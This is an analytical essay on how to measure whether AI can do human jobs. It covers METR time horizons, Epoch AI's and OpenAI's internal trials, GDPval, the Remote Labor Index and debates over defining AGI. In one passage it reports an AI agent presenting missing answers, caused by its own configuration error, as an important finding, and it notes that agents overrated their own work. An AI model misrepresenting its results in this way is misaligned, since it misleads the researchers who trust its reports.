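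Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks. They involve other people, unclear instructions and results that no program can score. Kwa, West and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be badly organised or ignore the project's conventions. Human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*.

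The size of this effect in practice is disputed, but it could be very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google are a small fraction of those extrapolated from METR's chart. Some of the difference would disappear if companies wrote better instructions and recorded more of what their employees know, but METR's task lengths don't include the time this preparation takes.

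## Trying AI on real jobs: tests inside OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI

An employer can test whether an AI can do a job by giving it some of the work instead of relying on benchmarks. Epoch AI did this with its own staff's work in October and November 2026. In November, Hong tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that Epoch calculates from many benchmarks.

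Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's October round, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

Epoch graded the models' work with the rubric it would use for an employee's, and only a score of 100% meant that it could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% with partial credit. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it, so they would have scored about zero if only finished tasks counted.

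The 65% also makes the remaining work look easier than it probably is, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Any researcher might make that mistake, but Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would mislead anyone who trusted the write-up.

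Other failures were matters of taste. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, but the model crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment.

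Requiring finished work on the first attempt is arguably stricter than what Epoch asks of its staff, who get comments on their drafts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an earlier trial that included feedback. The researcher Anson Ho had Claude Opus 4.5 write a newsletter article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems but created new ones, and Ho decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. The trial was in February, with a model that is now old, so it doesn't show how Fable 5.2 would respond to an editor. A fair test of "as good as an employee" would give the AI and a new employee the same rounds of feedback.

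Epoch has dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI can do is sensible for a test meant to find what AI still can't do, but it keeps the average down. Including the chart as a twelfth task, with equal weight and full marks, would have raised the leaders' average only from 65% to about 68%. But after several years of such removals, the models could still score 65% while doing most of what Epoch's staff did in 2026.

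### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Eleven tasks are too few to show how success varies with the length or type of work. OpenAI has far more data because its researchers use coding agents all day. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the agents finish what researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

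The rates differed greatly by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching a model's training for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers. Writing that code is a coding task even on the narrow reading, so AI's weakness outside software can't explain the low rate. A TechRadar summary of Udinmwen's article (2026) on the data gives the 25% as a failure rate of 75%. This overstates the failures, because the 75% includes any tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

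The difference between unaided and assisted success is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply that agents and researchers together succeeded at more than 70% of such tasks. However, a researcher may step in because the original request left out something that a human assistant would also have had to ask about, so an intervention isn't always a sign that the agent was failing.

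In the September report, OpenAI marked tasks using an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examined each session, decided whether the work had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. The November comparison used an updated method, so some details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain cases could change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegated 100 tasks, and the classifier could judge 75 of them and found that agents succeeded at 46% of those. The true success rate for all 100 would be between about 35%, if every uncertain task was a failure, and about 60%, if every one was a success. METR and Epoch found AI weakest on the kind of tasks whose results are hard to check, so the true rate is more likely to be in the lower part of that range.

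Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. OpenAI warned of this in November and said that the figures don't isolate changes in ability. This alone could produce the whole improvement. If an agent always succeeds at 70% of monitoring tasks and 20% of everything else, its overall success rate rises from 25% to 45% when monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated tasks to half.

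This probably happened to some extent, since OpenAI reported in September that monitoring was among the uses that had grown most since January. But it also reported that researchers had begun delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' progress. Testing the March and October agents on the same tasks would allow a cleaner comparison.

OpenAI's data, like the work tests published with GPT-6 Astra, don't include a human success rate. Researchers don't always finish a four-hour task without asking a colleague, and some of the things they try never work.

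OpenAI nevertheless considers one human standard met. Its goal was to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI's definition requires only that a system "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The word "can" makes this a low bar for reliability. An agent that finishes a third of day-long tasks unaided can do such tasks, but few managers would keep a human intern with that record. However, restarting an agent costs much less than having an intern start again, and a manager can run several agents at once.

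Researchers seem to find the agents very useful despite the failures. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September. The median researcher also said in a survey that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, though the question was hypothetical. If a team's output were proportional to its size, this would mean that six people with agents produced about as much as ten without them, an uplift of about 1.7. Even an uplift that large wouldn't show that the agents match a human, because an AI can make a team much more productive without being able to replace anyone on it.

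Most of the delegated tasks are also pieces of a project that a person has planned. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested agents on a whole research project. They asked them to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the published technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Even with experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the published technique's improvement. This is a hard standard, since researchers publish the ideas that worked, and most people given the same assignment would also have fallen short. But a research group exists to produce such ideas, and success at four-hour tasks is weak evidence that agents could do so.

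### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

OpenAI's success rates look very low compared with METR's time horizons, which by November suggested that the best models could do about half of software tasks that take a person a working week. Naam argues that the internal data are the better guide, and that people who extrapolate from METR's chart have badly overestimated what AI can do at work.

He compares horizons on benchmarks with horizons on companies' internal work, both at an 80% success rate. For the benchmark horizons, he uses estimates that convert a model's ECI score into the horizon METR would be expected to find. For the internal horizons, he uses OpenAI's November data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which includes data on work inside Google. For matched models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

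The gap grows if the benchmark figure comes from the most capable model available on September 1. That model's estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The agents at both companies therefore succeeded four times in five only on tasks that would take a person about that long or less.

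OpenAI's published rates make it possible to check the 12 minutes roughly. METR's logistic curve has two parameters, so two success rates are enough to fix it. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands (on a scale where each doubling counts equally) gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
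| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The table also supports his claim that the internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts, since it hardly changed in seven months. But his picture of near-stagnation depends on using the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same period, doubling about every five months, which isn't dramatically slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

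That choice is reasonable for an employer, but it makes the numbers unreliable. Both bands lie far above 16 minutes, so the 80% horizon is extrapolated from a part of the curve where agents fail more often than they succeed. If the October success rate for the longer band had been 32% instead of 35%, the result would have looked worse, but the implied 80% horizon would have risen from 16 minutes to 28 because the curve would have been steeper. Moss's finding of a roughly tenfold error in METR's 80% horizons suggests that the benchmark figures are no more reliable.

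One of three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons. It mixes many kinds of benchmark, and a model can gain points on it without getting better at long software tasks. This could well change the ratio of 33, but it can't remove the gap, because METR also measured GPT-6 Astra directly, without converting from the ECI, and found a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours. That is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data, although OpenAI's researchers may not have used Astra for every task.

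Public results give little support to another objection, that Anthropic may be so far ahead of OpenAI and Google that data from those two companies understate what the best AI can do. According to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI in October, and Fable 5.1 and Astra were about level on Epoch's own work. Anthropic could still have a much better unreleased model, or be better at using its agents. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR has studied research speed at Anthropic, which is different from the share of tasks that agents complete.

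The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but real work includes many of them. If more than a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed on 80% of them overall, so even a highly capable agent would have an 80% horizon of zero.

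Judging by OpenAI's success rates, impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If exactly a fifth of the tasks in both bands were impossible, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 44%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44. If half were impossible, it would rise to about four and a half hours, still less than the six to seven hours that Naam's ratio of 33 implies for the benchmarks. Half is also implausible for monitoring tasks, because agents succeeded at 79% of them, so at most 21% can have been impossible.

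Differences in how task length is measured may explain more of the gap. METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the project and would finish the same task much faster. For the online shop's repair, the two times differed by a factor of six. A similar difference here would reduce the 33-fold gap to between five- and sixfold.

Gaps this large also appear between different kinds of tasks, even when benchmarks and reality don't disagree. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that time horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, a gap at least as large as Naam's.

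Naam's main point still holds after these corrections. An AI with a horizon of many hours on METR's tasks fails most four-to-eight-hour tasks that it attempts alone inside the company that built it, and employers should plan for that. His multiples are much less certain, because different definitions of success, units of time or mixes of tasks could each change them by a large factor. The multiples also don't show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers.

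### Tests across many kinds of computer work

All of this concerns people who build or study AI, but most computer tasks belong to other professions. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval tries to cover those tasks. It uses realistic job tasks from across the US economy, written with the help of hundreds of experts, and compares the AI's results with a human baseline. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts shortly after the benchmark's release, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them by February 2026.

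Matching experts at a wide range of professional tasks would seem to satisfy a strong definition of AGI. But when Ho tried the AI systems of the time on three of his own tasks that month, none succeeded. The most mechanical task was copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, which takes Ho about two hours. One agent couldn't do the copying and pasting. Another transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

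GDPval's tasks come with everything the AI needs and end with a product that someone can grade. Ho's publishing task had many small steps in programs that behave oddly, and a mistake could have sent a garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. In a February report on benchmarks of economic value, Epoch AI concluded that progress on them will correlate with usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained for that progress to indicate full automation.

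Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval for a different reason. GDPval chooses its fields by their share of the economy, but they think a test of the best models should concentrate on work where an expensive model is worth its price. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it in November but did badly at software engineering. Their choice of fields makes sense for tracking the market for AI, but is less suitable for deciding whether an AI matches people at any computer task, since those tasks include cheap and ordinary work.

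The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from real freelance projects, including 3D design, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its finished work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

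Scores on the RLI are much lower than on GDPval. GPT-5.2, which had matched the experts on GDPval, reached 2.5% on the RLI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. These models had ample resources, including a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it, a separate "critic" agent reviewed it as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

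A human freelancer wouldn't score 100% on this measure either. If two equally good professionals did every project and the evaluators never called a tie, each would win half the time. Parity is therefore a rate of 50%, plus something for ties, and Fable 5 was perhaps only a quarter to a third of the way there. None of its three sample projects in the report was good enough for a client to accept. But the rate had increased more than sixfold in the less than a year since the RLI's release.

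The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its marks for older models agreed with the human evaluators'. For newer models that the judge had not seen, its marks were between two and three times the human figures: 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was a crude, untextured mass. A judge would discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which current AI does poorly. OpenAI's success rates also come from an AI judge, though nobody has shown that it makes similar errors.

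The RLI also casts doubt on using a time horizon for computer tasks in general. When the researchers grouped projects by how long the professional had taken, AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The models couldn't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. A curve that falls as tasks get longer doesn't fit these results, so a horizon of "a working week" has no clear meaning outside the kinds of work where length predicts difficulty.

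In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), the AI researcher and founder of DeepLearning.AI, proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" of the ability to take up a job. The test-taker, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that neither has seen in advance. For example, the test-taker might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

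Ng's design deals well with two weaknesses of benchmarks. Developers can't tune a model to questions the judge hasn't invented, and the training period gives the AI and the person the same context. An AI that forgot Monday's instructions by Thursday would probably fail, even if it could handle any single call perfectly.

The proposal leaves open how many jobs an AI would have to pass. A judge who knows AI's weak points could choose a job that exposes them, while a friendlier judge could choose call-centre work that the AI would pass. Passing one job would be far from showing generality. Testing 100 jobs at three days each would take 300 days of skilled human work and give only one comparison per job, which is too few to measure reliability. Even so, a panel of independent judges testing an AI on ten unrelated jobs would give better evidence about the broad reading than any of the scores published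 with GPT-6 Astra.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI by tasks rather than jobs, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. After using Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick judged it "almost" AGI in this sense because it still falls well behind people in some areas. That judgment is compatible with Epoch's finding that the same model didn't meet Epoch's standard for an employee. Mollick's definition explicitly leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

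### Why doing the tasks can fall short of doing the job

According to OpenAI's September report, its researchers were also contributing code faster with their agents, and in August the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up by as much, because many other steps can delay it. Some of the additional experiments may also be due to a significant increase in the computing power available to researchers.

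A simple model shows how much the other steps can matter. Let $f$ be the share of the time needed for a software project that goes into coding, and let AI make coding $u$ times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of projects a team can finish rises by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/u}$$

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time, and the rest goes into activities such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing it, and getting people to agree on it. If AI makes coding three times as fast and nothing else changes, $S$ is about 1.36, so the team finishes about 36% more projects. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, $S$ would rise only to about 1.67, which means about two-thirds more projects.

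In practice the other steps change too. Agents can shorten some of them. Several teams at OpenAI held regular sessions to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, but fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Faster coding can also lengthen other steps, because people have more code to review. So coding activity alone would be a poor measure of how much of a software company's work AI had taken over.

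The remaining work also changes when AI takes over a task. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to fill more of its researchers' time and to become the main limit on progress. Epoch AI gives the example of its podcast, which staff prepare for mostly by thinking of questions. If Claude became better at that, the quality of an episode would depend more on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho therefore thinks AI could do all three of his test tasks by early 2029 without replacing him.

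At the online shop, an agent might learn to repair the payment system, refund customers and answer their emails as well as the staff do. Because repairs would be so cheap, the shop would probably start changing its payment system every day instead of every month. Someone would then have to decide which changes were worth the risk, and notice when two changes that were harmless separately combined to charge customers twice. Nobody at the shop does that work now, so a test made from the staff's current tasks would not include it.

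## Proposals to drop or replace the threshold

The same AI can get very different results on different tests, and some researchers conclude that the threshold itself is flawed. They argue variously that nobody can define human-level performance at any task, that it is the wrong goal, that little would happen if an AI reached it, and that companies can pick whichever tasks suit them. A group writing in *Nature* argues instead that the threshold makes sense and that AI has already crossed it.

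### Whether the threshold can be defined

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar treats the definition as a mathematical problem. To call an AI "AGI", on this account, a person must also specify a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score the results, and what resources the AI may use. Majumdar then lists nine requirements, which include learning within a task, carrying experience over to new tasks and knowing how likely an answer is to be right. The simplest is breadth:

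$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mix of tasks, $\tau$ is a task drawn at random from $\mu$, $\Pi(\tau)$ is the AI's score on $\tau$, $\theta$ is the pass mark, and $\delta$ is the share of tasks the AI may fail.

Majumdar first proves that the same AI can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof uses one task that the AI does well and one that it does badly. The AI passes if the mix contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second. Less extreme mixes can also change the result. Suppose the online shop's agent handles 98% of payment faults correctly but only 60% of customer emails, and the standard is 95%. The agent passes if all its work is payment faults, but if half is emails, its success rate is 79% and it fails.

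Requiring the AI to do well on every possible mix of tasks doesn't avoid the choice, because one possible mix consists entirely of the AI's worst task. The AI would therefore have to succeed at every task, and some software tasks are impossible. No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, so an AI that had to do every software task could never qualify. Limiting the tasks to those that people can do solves this problem. Majumdar objects that all of the definition's meaning then comes from the limit. That is true but hardly a fault, since "match a human" is meant to set a limit.

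Majumdar also argues that an AI can lose its status as AGI through an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks, made by adding more of a task that it fails. But the proof only covers changes larger than $\delta$, the share of failures that the standard allows. An AI that fails 1% of tasks when the standard allows 5% still has enough breadth unless the mix changes by more than four percentage points. Only an AI right at the limit could lose its status through a tiny change, just as a student who passes an exam by one mark might fail if one question were different.

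The undecidability result sounds more damaging, because it seems to show that no computer program can certify AGI. Majumdar argues that whether an AI is AGI depends only on how it behaves, not on how its code is written, and that some AIs would qualify and others wouldn't. Majumdar then applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which implies that no program can examine the code of every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has such a property. Majumdar concludes that an AI can't reliably certify itself or an improved successor as AGI.

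Rice's theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every possible program. A method could still be right about one particular AI, or right 99% of the time. The theorem also covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's definition limits the AI's resources. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit for each, a tester can run the AI and count the successes. An AI that was improving itself could test its successor in the same way, without proving that either version was AGI.

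Testing a sample of tasks leaves some doubt, and Majumdar argues that no finite set of results can settle the question for every possible mix of tasks. For a known mix, though, the doubt shrinks quickly as more tasks are tested. If the standard allows a 5% failure rate, an AI that fails 10% of all tasks will fail five or fewer of 100 random ones only about 6% of the time.

These results would also rule out certifying human professionals. An excellent payments engineer may be bad at writing graphics drivers, a borderline candidate might fail a slightly different exam, and nobody can predict how well an applicant will work by inspecting their brain. Employers and licensing boards still certify people by naming a kind of work and testing a sample of it. Because AI ability is so uneven across tasks, an AI's certificate would need to specify the tasks much more precisely.

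Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI a "category error" when they don't specify the tasks. That is a good reason to specify the tasks, but not to stop forecasting. Sarma and colleagues also reject the idea of a single well-defined threshold, and treat AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications. A forecaster can still choose one of these concepts and estimate a date for it.

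### Measuring how fast an AI learns

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that generality is the wrong goal. The group, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, proposes replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills.

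They argue that people think of themselves as general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is poor by the standards of a chess program. They therefore consider it inconsistent to define generality as human breadth. Requiring success at everything a computer could possibly do would be consistent, but no system with finite resources could meet that definition.

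Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem as mathematical support. For example, a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and must guess the third. Whatever rule it follows, it will be right for exactly four of the eight possible strings. One rule can beat another only if some strings are more common than others. Similarly, a learning method does well on some problems only because it suits them, and it does worse on others. They infer that an AI that specialises in folding proteins will do so better than one that also has to fold laundry.

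But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, and nearly all of those are noise that nobody would want solved. The tasks people care about are a tiny, highly structured subset. Programs, for example, share languages, libraries and typical mistakes, so learning to fix one often helps with the next. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the measure to tasks of current and future human interest.

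Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share structure. It can also hurt when the tasks compete for a model's capacity. Which effect is larger for software is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle. The evidence so far favours breadth, because the leading coding agents of 2026 run on general models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, which also write essays and analyse data. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some of these models send each input to specialised parts of the network. That doesn't matter for a performance threshold, which depends only on how well the AI does the tasks.

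Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. The threshold of matching a human at any software task doesn't depend on either side being right, because it is based on what people can do, even if they can't do everything.

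SAI resembles François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which measures how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argued that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. If a veteran of 500 payment systems and a newcomer repair the same fault equally well, they rank equally under a performance threshold, but the newcomer ranks higher on Chollet's measure. Unlike Goldfeder and colleagues, he wants to compare AI with people and is willing to call human intelligence general in a limited sense.

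Learning speed matters for some decisions. Suppose the online shop can choose between a finished agent, which repairs 80% of faults on its first day and never improves, and a learner, which starts at 20% and reaches 95% after a month. A first-day test favours the finished agent, which would be the better choice for an emergency this weekend, but the learner would be better for a permanent job.

As a replacement for the threshold, however, SAI has many of the same problems. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition in OpenAI's charter because testing it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks, but testing SAI would also require someone to choose the tasks on which to measure learning speed. Their definition still refers to any task that humans can do, and they leave others to decide which tasks beyond human ability are useful. They also don't say how fast an AI would have to learn.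 SAI can therefore guide research, but researchers would have no way to tell when they had achieved it.

Scores on a test of learning can also approach the maximum as quickly as scores on a test of skill. This happened during 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, which follows Chollet's idea.

### Whether anything happens at the threshold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025, when some commentators were already calling OpenAI's o3 model AGI. They argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, which undoubtedly worked and had immediate effects on the war. AGI would have no obvious moment of success. Its effects would depend on adoption, which took decades for electricity and computers. Companies would have to build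 useful products, train staff and reorganise work, and people would meanwhile move to tasks that AI couldn't yet do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do. For example, if society refuses to let AI run large experiments on patients, no AI can outperform a medical researcher at the whole job, however capable it is. They conclude that OpenAI's charter definition describes the state of the world rather than an AI system, and that nobody could test in a laboratory whether an AI meets it.

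One answer is to count what an AI could do if people allowed it, which is how *Defining AI Agents* explains DeepMind's levels. In medicine, it's still a problem to find out what the AI could do. Coding is easier to test, because an AI can work on a copy of a company's code without putting anyone at risk.

Some effects of AI also arrive without decades of adoption. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-assisted translation of the 500,000-line Bun project into another programming language in under two weeks, and an AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Each flaw could let a user with limited access take control of a computer. An attacker with the same AI could exploit such flaws without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. These cases count against the claim that AI's effects always come slowly, but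 they do less to defend AGI as a threshold, since an AI could do both and still be worse than people at most other work.

A declaration of AGI can also have serious consequences for companies that have agreed by contract to act on it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that a threshold in a contract changes both companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same. Under OpenAI's former agreement with Microsoft, a confirmed declaration would have ended revenue payments. That effect came from the contract rather than from anything AGI would do, so it leaves most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument intact.

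A threshold can also be defined by a consequence. For example, AI could meet the threshold when a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The company would have to consider the cost of reorganising, the errors that people would no longer catch and everything its staff know that the AI doesn't. Slow adoption is a much weaker objection to such a threshold, because a company that preferred the AI would already have found a way to use it. But the definition would apply only to that company, and a hospital might make the opposite choice for years.

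Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, might cause a sudden change. They want an early warning of this but say that definitions of AGI don't provide one, because an AI could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models that overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If that is right, the threshold to watch is the automation of AI research, which could come before AI matches people at other software tasks, such as bookkeeping.

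The camps behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree less about the importance of a high threshold than those titles suggest. Their joint essay in Asterisk from November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. It would also learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans. Both camps agree that the world would not be normal if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade. People could no longer stay ahead by moving to other tasks, because a strong AGI could learn new work as well as anyone.

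Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think an AI would need long experience of the real world to become that capable, so the pace of adoption would also limit the pace of development. Their objection to milestones is therefore convincing when AGI is defined modestly, such as by a score on a set of exams, but much less convincing for strong AGI. They also don't assume that AI will stay weak. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and its author finds it hard to see how such systems could fall far short of AGI.

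### Who picks the tasks

If the verdict depends on the mix of tasks, whoever picks the mix can strongly influence it. Suppose an AI beats professionals at 60 of 100 tasks. A company that picks 20 tasks after seeing the results can truthfully announce that its AI won on all 20. If an outsider had picked 20 at random beforehand, the chance of the AI winning on all of them would have been less than one in 100,000.

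Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge whether a definition of AGI is fit to be a public standard. Five criteria concern the definition itself. Competent people should be able to agree on the result of a test. The definition should require a broad range of tasks that nobody can adjust after seeing the results. It should state whether the AI must set its own goals or may work from prompts. It should specify the people or other standard for comparison, and its meaning should stay stable over time. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement and scores one example of each kind:

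| What the definition counts | Example | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "Better than people at many cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Place on a scale | DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
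| Human mental abilities | The ten-ability score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning | Chollet's definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position is to set no threshold, on the grounds that people who disagree about intelligence often disagree about values. It scores low on testability and is not scored on anything else.

Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. He does not score the answers, because a definition can be technically good even if its author profits from it.

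Aguilera Briones tests the framework on a typical claim from 2023 to 2025, that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance definition could support the claim. The ten-ability score uses the same well-educated adult but requires a match on every ability, and the models of the time could store almost nothing in long-term memory. The claim therefore combined the comparison human from a demanding definition with the test from a lenient one. Those models also did badly on Chollet's puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%, though newer models have since scored far higher.

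People who make such claims can answer that the other definitions demand too much. If an AI does most of what an educated adult gets paid for, insisting on a humanlike memory or skill at odd puzzles may seem pedantic. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument about which definition society should use, one that its supporters should make openly while saying what they stand to gain.

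Performance definitions scored low partly because of the example used, which no organisation had published. Aguilera Briones constructed it from popular claims that don't specify the tasks or which humans to compare against, and scored it without an independent check. A careful performance test, such as Epoch AI's comparison of models with its own staff, can do much better, although that test is still narrow. The criteria are a good reason to fix the tasks in advance and have someone with no stake choose them, but they don't show that performance is the wrong thing to measure.

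### A bar that rises with better tools

Genewein and colleagues point out that even with fixed tasks, a threshold defined by human performance keeps rising, because better technology and education make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligent AI at any task by building one themselves and asking it to do the task.

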